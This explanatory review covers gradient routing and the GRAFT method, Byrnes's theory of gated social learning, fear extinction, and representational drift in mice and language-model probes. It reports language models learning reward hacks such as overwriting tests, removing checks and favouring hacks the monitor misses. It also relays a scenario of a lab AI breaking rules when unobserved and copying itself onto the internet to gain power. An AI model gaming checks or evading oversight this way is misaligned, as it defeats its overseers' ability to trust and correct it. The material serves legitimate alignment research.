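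The reward that follows from a state depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent used to succeed from a certain state half the time and now succeeds 90% of the time, a frozen value model still gives that state a value of 0.5. The frozen model also can't learn to recognise anything new. And since the language model is trained to score well on a fixed function, it can learn to exploit any mistakes in that function, as it could with the fixed reward function that the value model replaced.

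## Gradient routing: choosing which examples may update which parameters

Freezing a parameter stops every training example from updating it, while gradient routing lets the designer specify which parameters each example may update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which is the most developed working form of a gate. The designer picks a region of the network before training and directs the relevant updates to it.

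### How the mask works

A neural network learns by computing how its error on an example would change with each parameter (the gradient) and moving the parameters so as to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ(i) ∂Lᵢ/∂θⱼ

Here η is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the error on training example i, and mⱼ(i) is the mask for parameter j on that example. The mask works like the factor g in the moon example, but its value depends on a label on the training example. Cloud and colleagues mostly set the mask to 0 or 1, but in one experiment they set it as low as −0.75 for some neurons, which reversed the updates those neurons would otherwise have received.

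In practice they mask the outputs of a few layers. If a layer's output is a, the program passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) equals a but counts as a constant when the program computes gradients. The sum is always a, so the network's prediction doesn't change. The gradient through the layer is m times what it would have been, and at m = 0 nothing flows back through it to earlier layers either. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute all the gradients normally and then set some to zero before the update. In their tests this disrupted training less.

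Routing a few examples can also affect examples that weren't routed. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, in its middle layers, the word "California" could only update the parameters feeding one particular number in the model's internal activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other words they hadn't routed. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed examples, it also helps with similar ones, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

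### A gridworld with partial labels

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing in reinforcement learning on a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. They wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but the training program could only sometimes distinguish the diamond from the ghost. In each episode, each of their two squares was under oversight with probability p. If the agent ended on a square without oversight, the program recorded only that the agent had reached one of the two. The agent could observe which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

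The agent's policy combined two subnetworks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, using weights set by a third network. Reaching either the diamond or the ghost earned a reward of 1. Episodes labeled as reaching the diamond updated only the diamond expert, and those labeled as reaching the ghost updated only the ghost expert. Unlabeled episodes updated both. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

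They compared this with two ordinary ways of using the same labels:

- Penalising the agent for reaching a ghost under oversight taught it to avoid those ghosts and head for nearby ones without oversight.
- Training only on labelled episodes failed to produce the best behaviour when p was below 40%.

Routing did better than both at low levels of oversight. It gave useful results at 1%, and at 5% it matched what the other methods achieved with six times as much oversight. At 10%, however, an agent trained on a random tenth of all episodes, with every outcome labelled, ended with a return about 0.2 higher than the routed agent's, though it learned three to four times more slowly. The routed agent rarely sought out a ghost, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

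### RETAIN and FORGET

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to much larger models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to train language models on a flawed reward function without teaching them specification gaming, which they call reward hacking. Their monitor caught some kinds of hack and always missed others.

GRAFT adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of a frozen language model. The RETAIN adapter is meant to learn the intended behaviour and the FORGET adapter the unintended behaviour. Both are active while the model attempts a task. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, both adapters learn from it. If the monitor flags the attempt, the program masks the update to RETAIN and doubles the update to FORGET. After training, the developers delete FORGET.

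The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a penalty. An unflagged attempt changes two adapters, while a flagged one changes only one. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as unflagged ones, and so would favour hacks that the monitor misses. The optimiser, Adam, normally rescales updates by the typical size of the gradient, which would undo the doubling. Ward and colleagues therefore have Adam estimate that size from the unmasked gradients.

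They also left flagged attempts out of the average used for scoring. Normally, the program scores each attempt by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward for several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose two flagged hacks earn 1 each, an honest success earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the success scores +0.25 and the failure scores −0.75, and RETAIN learns mostly from the negative score. Without the flagged attempts, the average is 0.5, and the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5.

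Finally, some training uses only RETAIN, because the developers will keep that adapter. These "anchor" updates ideally come from a separate task that the model cannot hack.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat in three ways, of which the monitor caught only the first: replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that it had used each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

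With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most attempts. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that hack, but the model then removed the check on about 26% of attempts, and a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. Deleting the FORGET adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before training. The model's success rate on a version of the task that ruled out cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added and deleted the same adapters without routing, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts, so the lower rate depended on the masking.

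Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, the model received a reward of 1 for answering a simple question and, if the question was about colour, another 0.1 for using each of four words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed answers whose only such word was "indeed", and penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method, but it often scored lower on the intended task than a penalty did. The anchor updates here penalised flagged attempts, so the monitor wasn't entirely separate from the reward. Without the anchor updates' penalty, performance on the intended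 task fell to nearly zero in two environments.

In a third experiment, Qwen3-32B learned by imitating recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30% of the time. The researchers ran each method once, and the differences were unclear without the instruction to cheat.

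### Misses and false alarms

GRAFT tolerated random misses by the monitor fairly well. In the toy environments, Ward and colleagues reduced the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty did at every level, and even at 10% it often led to much less than no intervention did.

The kind of hacks a monitor misses can matter more than the number. In a toy addition environment, swapping the hacks the monitor caught with those it missed made the GRAFT model hack at a rate of about 60%. Before training, the original monitor caught the kind that made up roughly four-fifths of the hacks in that environment, so the swapped monitor would have started by catching only about a fifth. The same swap did little harm in two environments where the monitor could still catch a substantial share of the hacks.

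Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why undetected hacks often disappear too. First, a model that already earns the extra reward through detected hacks gains less from using others. Second, if FORGET already makes a hack likely, repeating the hack changes RETAIN less. Third, FORGET may absorb updates from similar hacks, though they consider their evidence for this weak. The second and third reasons apply only if what FORGET learns from detected hacks carries over to undetected ones.

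The evidence for absorption is better in models trained from scratch. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, routed the Spanish into a few parameters and then deleted those parameters. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or parts of words), the remaining parameters learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) labelled only half the data for the abilities they wanted to remove. Ordinary training needed 0.60 of its full amount to match the performance that remained with routing, and 0.85 to match what remained when they left out the labelled data instead.

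If the monitor raises a false alarm on an honest attempt, only FORGET learns from that attempt, and the developers later delete what it learned. Ward and colleagues didn't vary the rate of false alarms, but Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both false alarms and misses in the two-language experiment. Routing generally left the model worse at English than filtering did, though the gap narrowed as the labels got worse. Routing also removed Spanish more thoroughly at most error rates, but not when the labels caught all the Spanish.

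### A gate for the critic

None of these experiments gated a critic's updates. In the gridworld, a separate value network learned from every episode. GRAFT's training method compares attempts with each other instead of using a critic. The design below is an illustration, not a published system.

Let w be the moon's weight, set by hand to 10. The gate blocks any update that would lower w unless some condition holds. The simplest version drops the blocked updates. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a milder method, hysteretic Q-learning, which uses a smaller learning rate for negative TD errors than for positive ones. It is meant for teams of agents, where a good action can score badly because of a teammate's mistake. However, such learners still tend towards poor policies when random rewards are misleading.

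Random rewards cause a problem for the moon too. Suppose each visit pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a free weight u on the night sky is always active with the moon. Learning first lowers u until it nearly cancels w. After that, a good visit raises both weights and a bad one lowers only u. The total V settles where the average changes cancel:

½(1 − V) − V = 0, so V = ⅓

At that point w still rises by an average of α/3 per visit, and u falls by the same amount. With α = 0.1, w gains another 10 over about 300 visits. The designer therefore also has to stop w from rising above 10, and even then u cancels nearly all of w.

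Sending the blocked updates to a separate module works better. The moon gets a second weight v, which starts at 0 and serves as FORGET. The critic computes its errors from the full value, including v, but the planner uses the value without v. With a reward of 0, the moon's full value falls to 0, after which no error remains to push other weights down.

The gate also has to mask the other weights during those visits. If u and v both learn, each ends at −5, and the planner values the moon and night sky together at 5. More companions would lower that value further, as they did with the springs. If only v learns, it ends at −10 and the planner still values the pair at 10. But then the agent can't learn from those visits that the garden is dangerously cold, for example, because v absorbs that error too.

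The designer must also choose which value to pass back to earlier steps. If the update uses the moon's full value, a step that leads to the moon becomes worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. If it uses the planner's value, the step becomes worth 9, and the agent can learn useful steps, as Byrnes's plan requires.

### Who decides when the gate opens

The condition can't come from the reward function, because the gate is there to resist it. The sign of the error doesn't help either. A reward function that ignores human flourishing produces negative errors, and so might a correct discovery that the designers attached the value to the wrong concept. A person or a separate monitor has to tell these cases apart. That is harder than spotting the word "actually" in an answer, because it requires a judgement about whether the concept deserves its value. (In Byrnes's theory of human social feelings, an innate signal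 that other people are present does a similar job.)

A wrong label can block a correction, so that the planner keeps pursuing the wrong thing at full strength, or allow an update that erodes the hand-set value. Suppose the moon is the only active concept, the critic drops blocked updates, and the monitor allows 1% of the updates it should block. The value then shrinks by an average of 0.1% per visit and halves after about 690 visits.

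The separate module protects against this second mistake. Once v has reached −10, the error is 0, so opening the gate by accident changes nothing. But this also means the designers can't accept a correction by opening the gate. They would have to add v to w themselves, after checking that v hasn't also picked up errors unrelated to the moon.

### The gate still depends on the world model

The gate controls changes to w, but the planner calculates the moon's value as w times x, where x is the activity that represents the moon. If the critic's errors can also train the world model, learning can lower x. With w at 10, x at 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, an error of −10 changes x by 0.001 × (−10) × 10 = −0.1, so the moon's value falls from 10 to 9 even though w hasn't changed. To prevent this, the designer would need to block the gradient from flowing back into x, as the stop function does.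 Setting only w's gradient to zero, as Shilov and colleagues do with their chosen parameters, wouldn't be enough.

Even then, x can change as the world model learns to make better predictions. GRAFT largely avoids this problem because the original language model stays frozen beneath the adapters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation their method creates would survive later training, which an agent that keeps learning would always be undergoing.

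If x comes to represent street lamps, a gate that uses x to recognise the moon will block the updates that would lower the value of street lamps. A reviewer who looks at the agent's surroundings could notice the mistake and let those updates through. But this wouldn't return the value to the moon, because the moon now activates a different pattern, whose weight nobody has set to 10.

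## Human social feelings: a theory of learning gated by the presence of people

In gradient routing, someone has to label each training example to control the gate. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes that people are born with a gate that needs no labels, though nobody has yet found the brain circuit for it. According to this theory, people learn to recognise others and their feelings from direct contact, and this learning pauses when they merely think about someone. That might explain how a person can keep caring for years about a friend who lives abroad.

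### A detector that learns only part of the time

The brain has the same difficulty as Byrnes's plan for "human flourishing", because its world model has no labels. The cortex builds its concepts from scratch during a person's life, so no gene can specify which neurons will represent the fact that Jun has just told you that Xiu thinks you're cute. The news still feels good, and Byrnes attributes that feeling to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the brain's innate reward function but no information about Jun or Xiu.

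The theory starts with innate circuits in the brainstem that crudely detect faces, voices, ways of walking and certain kinds of touch. Any of these cues can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species. The circuits make mistakes, just as an innate spider detector might respond to a centipede and miss a motionless venomous spider.

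A predictor then learns which concepts active in the world model occur with the flag. Its output alone can also switch on the flag, so thinking of a friend can do so even when no face is in view.

If the predictor were always trained on the innate cues alone, it would soon stop responding to thoughts of absent people. With nobody there, the cues would give 0, so each thought of an absent friend would lower the predictor's output, just as each unrewarded visit lowered the moon's value. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the brain sets the predictor's learning rate to zero whenever the cues detect nobody. The predictor would then still respond to thoughts of absent people, but those thoughts wouldn't change it.

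Taken literally, this rule lets the predictor learn only when a person is present. It would then get only positive examples, so it could avoid all error by responding to everything as if it were a person. The 2024 account of a similar predictor, for spiders, suggests a better rule, in which learning depends on whether you are paying attention to what you see. The predictor would then also learn when you look at an empty room.

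Attention also determines what the predictor learns. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. A reflex turns their eyes and attention to the spider, which ends the daydream, so the predictor links the alarm to the spider's shape and movement rather than to Swift. One critic objected that the predictor would still link the alarm to everything else in mind at the time, such as a person standing nearby or the fabric of one's clothes. In reply, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argues that attention shifts about ten times a second, so fewer things are in mind together than the critic supposes.

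### From another person's feelings to a reward

To produce compassion, the reward function needs a signal of how the other person feels, as well as the flag that a person is present. Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body, so the concepts of feelings that become active are those that fit the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active, and a second predictor, which has learned what stress is from the observer's own body, responds to it. This predictor is also gated, and learns only while people attend to their own bodily feelings. Zoe's displeasure produces a negative reward if the observer regards her as a friend. The reward is positive if she is an enemy, which Byrnes offers as an explanation of spite.

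In this theory, the gated learning happens in the circuit that generates reward, and the critic learns as usual. A locked weight in the critic stays fixed even when rewards contradict it. Here, each thought of a friend in pain produces a new negative reward, so ordinary TD updates keep the critic's value for hurting friends low, and there is no error for the free weights to cancel.

### The button that harms distant aliens

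Byrnes illustrates the theory with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for any signal ever to pass between them. In return, Omega would prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Nobody would ever know. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse each day, and he would refuse the tenth, which would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

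Byrnes compares this with an AI in a laboratory whose reward depends only on visible behaviour and outcomes. The AI sometimes breaks a rule and benefits without being caught. From this it learns to break rules when it won't be detected, first in small matters and eventually in large ones, such as copying itself onto the internet to gather power. Byrnes also has a series of chances to do harm in secret, but he does not learn to take them.

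But the button does have a consequence for Byrnes. When he thinks about the aliens' suffering, he feels a displeasure he describes as no less real than stubbing his toe. If the tea is worth 1 to him and the thought of the dead aliens brings −10, pressing the button has a value of −9, and thinking about it again doesn't change that. An agent rewarded only for the tea would value the same act at 1.

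Byrnes has never met these aliens. He supposes that they have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so his innate cues might not let him recognise them if he did meet them. His concern for them comes entirely from what his predictors learned around people. Without a gate, repeatedly thinking about the aliens would eliminate his reaction, and he would eventually accept the tea.

Readers doubted that people are so reliable. One guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that most people behave well because they depend on others and expect to be caught. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes largely agreed. He said that compassion is what needs explaining, because one would expect a learning algorithm to produce indifference, so his argument requires only that some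 people refuse to press the button.

### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind, whether in mating, fighting, parenting or herding, so Byrnes is confident that they have innate ways of detecting one another. He is also confident about the learned predictors, feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and learning rates, and considers the circuit for compassion speculative and oversimplified at best. He still uses the words "a sketch" in the title of the third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He guesses that the flag is somewhere in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. Researchers could look for it by finding an innate face detector and tracing its outputs. He doesn't know how the brain would set a learning rate to zero, though it might cancel the error signal or use a separate chemical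 signal, perhaps acetylcholine.

Studies of rats are compatible with the theory but don't test the gate. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly towards. He concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this behavior, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. An experiment on the gate would have to check whether the predictor responds to a remembered companion without being updated, and is updated when the companion is present.

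Some of Byrnes's own examples count against a strict gate. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes people who regard bees as automatons but start to care about them after reading a blog post, perhaps without seeing a bee in the meantime. The post may change their concept of a bee so that it now activates a predictor that has stayed the same. The gate would then be intact, but it would protect their feelings less than it seems to. Byrnes also thinks that people often shut out another's suffering because doing so feels better, which could make them callous without any change in the predictor.

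It also isn't clear that the gate could stay closed indefinitely, and Byrnes leaves the question open. In a dialogue with himself, his pessimistic side observes that people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, so kindness may need occasional contact with people who might catch you misbehaving. His optimistic side replies that this could depend on some setting in the brain that designers of an AI could change.

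### When a prediction confirms itself

The arrangement that lets people care about absent friends can also preserve a groundless fear. A predictor that has linked spiders to alarm can set off the alarm by itself, and the alarm then seems to confirm the prediction. Byrnes gives no equation for this, but a simple one shows how the trap works. Let p be the predicted alarm, s the alarm that the senses alone would produce, and d the share of the actual reaction that comes from the prediction:

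reaction = d p + (1 − d) s

error = reaction − p = (1 − d)(s − p)

Suppose p is 10 and the spider is harmless, so s is 0. If d is 0, the error is −10, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the fear halves after about seven encounters. If d is 0.9, the error is −1 and the fear takes about 69 encounters to halve. If d is 1, the error is always 0 and the fear never fades. This has the same effect as setting the learning rate to zero, although the rate is still 0.1.

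A safe encounter can make fear worse if the fear distorts what a person perceives. Someone who is afraid of dogs may mistake a friendly leap for an attack. If that raises s to 12 while d is 0.5, the error is +1 and the fear grows.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls an expectation that resists evidence in this way a "trapped prior". In statistics, a prior is a belief held before new evidence arrives. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* applies the idea to fear of spiders. Byrnes argues that the brain has no innate signal that a garden spider doesn't merit alarm, so thousands of harmless encounters may fail to correct the fear, and correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

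### What exposure therapy changes

In exposure therapy, people repeatedly face what they fear in a safe setting and find that the harm they expected doesn't occur. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) describes how a therapist and client first rank the feared situations. For a socially anxious client, meeting two or three friends might rank near the bottom and giving a public talk at the top. In the equation above, starting with the less feared situations might help if a weaker prediction makes up a smaller share of the reaction and sensory input a larger one.

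Exposure therapy is especially effective for specific phobias, and it can be brief. Telch, York and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Brief Fear Memory Reactivation Procedure for Enhancing Exposure Therapy*, looked for ways to improve a standard treatment in which people with a marked fear of spiders or snakes confront the real animal in a single session. Exposure would achieve nothing if phobias were completely sealed, so for many people d must be less than 1, or the therapy must lower it.

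Researchers still disagree about how exposure therapy works. One possibility is habituation, in which a response weakens because the stimulus is repeated, but according to *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025), habituation explains surprisingly little. A leading alternative builds on the account of learned fear in Craske et al. (2014), where a neutral cue becomes frightening because it reliably predicts something bad. When the cue appears during therapy and nothing bad follows, the patient learns a second association, between the cue and safety, which competes with the first. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (2025) explains that the first association remains.

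The old fear can therefore return with time, in a different place from where the new learning happened, or after the original harm unexpectedly recurs (*How Fear Memory is Updated*, 2025). Likewise, a locked weight in a critic regains its effect wherever the concepts that offset it are absent. About 30% of patients treated with exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) still have clinical-level symptoms, though possibly for other reasons too.

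Exposure therapy is also some evidence against Byrnes's claim that predictors don't learn from imagination. Treatment for PTSD usually includes imaginal exposure, in which patients repeatedly call the traumatic memory to mind. This would make little sense if fear never changed without a real stimulus. It doesn't refute the theory, because patients also confront real situations and because a vivid memory produces real bodily reactions, from which a predictor might learn. But a gate that completely blocks learning from every thought seems unlikely.

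### A physical lock on fear memories

Researchers have found something closer to a lock on fear memories in adult animals. They typically create a fear memory by playing a tone and giving the animal a mild shock, then extinguish it by playing the tone many times without the shock until the animal stops freezing at the sound. The fear often returns later in adults, but *Brain proteins make fears last* (The Scientist, 2009) reports that it does not return in rats under three weeks old. This suggests that extinction erases the memory in young animals and only suppresses it in adults.

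Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009), in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, linked this change to perineuronal nets, lattices of protein and sugar molecules that form around certain neurons. In young mice, the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, became much more numerous at about the age when the animals lost the ability to erase a fear. When the researchers dissolved the nets in adults with an enzyme, extinction could erase fears that the animals learned afterwards, as it can in the young.

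*Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* (2024) reports that injecting the enzyme after fear training but before extinction had no effect. The nets apparently have to be present while the memory forms for it to resist erasure. If they only shielded a memory that had already formed, dissolving them after training would also have made it erasable.

Later work supports the main result by a different method. *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (Poli, Viglione and colleagues, 2023) used mice without a protein that helps the nets condense. These mice had weaker nets but the usual total amount of the nets' main ingredients. They learned to fear a tone as well as ordinary mice did and lost the fear faster. A week after extinction, they still froze less than ordinary mice, both in a neutral chamber and in the chamber where they had been shocked. The difference remained after 42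 days, though in the shock chamber it held for only the first two of four tones. Each group had ten mice.

The mice weren't simply forgetting, because both kinds began equally afraid when Poli and colleagues waited nine days before starting extinction in another set of animals. But the altered mice lacked the protein throughout their lives and outside the amygdala too, so the experiment can't show that the nets in the amygdala were responsible.

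Besides protecting fear memories, the nets appear to help animals form and recall them. *Perineuronal Nets in the Adult Sensory Cortex Are Necessary for Fear Learning* (2017) found that changes in the nets of the auditory cortex are vital for learning to fear a tone. *Combined loss of brevican, neurocan, tenascin-C and tenascin-R* (2025) attributes poor recall of fear in mice without those four molecules to the loss of nets. Removing a net can therefore damage the memory as well as its protection. Even in adults with intact nets, extinction temporarily stops them from freezing in fear, because the nets preserve the memory but don't guarantee the behaviour that used to go with it.

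### Why a gate alone does not produce kindness

A gate on value updates can preserve a phobia just as well as it preserves compassion. In 2025 Byrnes presented paused updates as part of the reason people don't learn to press Omega's button. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stands by the details but says he was wrong to associate limited updating with kindness in general. He now thinks that limited updating by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. People don't press the button because their reward depends on whether they believe the aliens are happy.

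Risk aversion can look like kindness while an agent is weak. An AI that does not care about people but fears being caught will behave well until it has a plan that is almost certain to succeed. Byrnes notices a similar fear in himself. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out. On reflection, though, he thinks he is honest mainly because he takes pride in honesty, and he traces that pride to a different innate reward, which comes from the approval of people he admires.

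Byrnes expects that an AI whose only social drive is a reward for other people's happiness might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. He would add a reward for approval to restrain it, but that reward could lead the AI to win approval by lying to people or brainwashing them. He doesn't know what balance between the two rewards would be safe.

Byrnes is also no longer inclined to rely on stopping the updates. Continued learning eventually leads to specification gaming, and stopping it leaves the AI's old feelings attached to concepts that have since changed. He finds both outcomes unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, as they do in people, and trust the AI to use foresight to protect the values it considers important.

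## Fixed readouts when the neural code changes

A frozen critic depends on a world model that keeps learning, and this learning can change the pattern that encodes a concept even if the concept's meaning stays the same. This change is called representation drift. A readout is any fixed set of weights that turns a pattern of activity into a number, so a frozen critic is a readout, as are the probes that researchers use to monitor language models. Neuroscientists have measured how fast drift makes a readout less accurate.

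### How a turn in the code changes the value

So far the moon has had a single activity, x. In a neural network its pattern usually spans many units, with a critic weight for each, so x and w are both vectors and each points in some direction. The critic multiplies them unit by unit and adds up the results, which gives

V = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. A designer who writes a value of 10 onto the moon would point w along the moon's pattern, so θ starts at 0. If learning then turns the pattern without changing its length, the value becomes

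V = 10 cos θ

Small turns barely change the value. It is 9.8 after a turn of 10 degrees and 8.7 after 30 degrees. It falls to half its original size at 60 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees. Beyond that it becomes negative, so at 120 degrees the critic assigns the moon a value of −5 and the agent avoids it.

With two units, the weights might be (10, 0) and the moon's pattern (1, 0). After the pattern turns by 60 degrees, it is (0.5, 0.87), and the critic's value for the moon drops from 10 to 5. The world model can still recognise the moon and predict where it will rise as well as before, but the link between the pattern and the value has weakened.

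Meanwhile, another concept may move into the old direction. If street lamps come to activate the pattern (1, 0), the critic assigns them a value of 10, twice the moon's value. Even a concept 30 degrees away from the old direction gets 8.7.

The angle alone can overstate the damage. A pattern that changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) has turned by 45 degrees, but its value is still 10, because the new activity is in a unit with zero weight. In a network with thousands of units, a pattern can change in many directions without affecting a given readout. How much real drift is harmless in this way has to be measured.

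### Recordings from mice

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the colour of the first stretch of wall indicated which way to turn for a reward. For about a month they recorded the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an association area that the mice needed for the task. The mice kept performing almost perfectly, but only about 7% of the neurons had a consistent relationship with the animal's behaviour over intervals of 10 to 20 days.

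A decoder whose weights were fixed on one day became worse at distinguishing left trials from right over the following days, but stayed above chance for more than a week. This was partly because neurons tended to lose or gain a preference for one kind of trial, and only about 5% switched from one preference to the other. A value written onto such a code would mostly fade and seldom turn negative.

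Driscoll and colleagues also found that when two of the mice learned additional cues, the neurons that responded to those cues were more likely than a random sample to have responded to familiar cues within the previous ten days. Fixed weights on those neurons could therefore give a new cue some of the value meant for an old one.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the same recordings to estimate how much a readout has to change to keep up with the neural code. They fitted weights that estimated a mouse's position from the activity of 100 to 200 neurons. Within a single day, the estimates were off by about 47 cm on average in a 4.5-metre maze, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Weights fitted on one day did worse on other days, and the error grew with the time between them. One set of weights fitted to many days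 at once did fairly well, but never as well as weights fitted to each day separately.

Changing the weights by 12–25% between sessions was enough to restore most of the accuracy. A simple learning rule, which adjusts each weight a little after each error, kept up with the drift by changing the weights about 10% a day. It would have needed 93% a day on simulated drift with no structure, so real drift is much easier to track than random change. With 1,238 neurons pooled from several mice, it needed less than 4% a day. Even so, Rule and colleagues conclude that part of the drift will eventually destroy any readout with fixed weights. Choosing reliable neurons in advance doesn't solve this, because neurons that had been reliable didn't always stay stable.

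*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the part of the brain that processes smell, a classifier fitted on the first day was close to chance after 32 days. A preprint of the same study (Schoonover and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to estimate what would happen to a hand-set value. The squared correlation between responses was 0.52 at 8 days apart, 0.31 at 16 and 0.08 at 32. The square root of each figure behaves roughly like cos θ, so a value of 10 assigned to a smell would fall to about 7.2, then 5.6, then 2.8.

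Schoonover and colleagues also tested whether the neural code for a smell drifts less when the smell is important. They gave mice a foot shock along with one smell, and the mice kept fleeing from that smell for the rest of the experiment. The neural pattern for that smell still rotated by about 1.2 degrees a day, no slower than the patterns for neutral smells. Daily exposure did slow the drift. Patterns for smells that the mice met every day rotated by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar smells, but the rate rose to 1.0 once the daily exposure ended. An agent that often thinks about the moon might similarly slow the drift of its code for the moon.

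The frightened mice show that behaviour can persist after the neural code changes. Their brains may have kept updating the readout, or they may have relied on a more stable source. One candidate is the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of smell processing. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that a classifier's accuracy in awake mice fell from 52% to 33% across recordings made four weeks apart, still well above chance. A designer would like to attach a value to a stage at least this stable. But early sensory stages encode smells and edges, while a concept like "human flourishing" would presumably be encoded among learned associations, where Driscoll and colleagues saw so much change.

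These failures may overstate the problem for the brain's own readouts. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* uses a model in which only the excitability of neurons changes from day to day. The model reproduces the measured decline in similarity and could explain why a researcher's decoder might fail while the brain's readout stays accurate. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that some apparent drift occurs because animals don't take in the same stimulus in the same way each time.

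The largest recent recording suggests that drift may be orderly. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. The correlation between two sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for those furthest apart. Four regions of the cortex drifted at similar rates and tended to depart from the general trend at the same time. The change was consistent with a rotation of the whole code, which would preserve the arrangement of places in the maze relative to each other. If a world model drifted like that, a designer could measure how a few well-known concepts had rotated and apply the same rotation to the value weights. However, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between very different smells also changed, so a designer can't assume that drift will preserve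 the relations between concepts.

### Probes in language models

Mouse brains differ from artificial networks in many ways that might affect drift, so linear probes on language models provide closer evidence. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that detects a property, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers often train a probe once and keep using it after updating the model. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

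Some probes still work after a model is heavily retrained. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model and one trained to follow instructions. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

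This directly tests the cosine rule. For the reasoning models, the rule predicted that the old probes would keep 82–86% of the separation a new probe could achieve. They kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the turn was in directions the probes don't measure. In our example, a turn of 35 degrees would leave the moon with a value of at least 8.2.

Other probes fail after much lighter training. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, 43–54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, and about 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. The damage depended heavily on the concept. Probes that detect personal information had a large drop in 57% of all tests, compared with only 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

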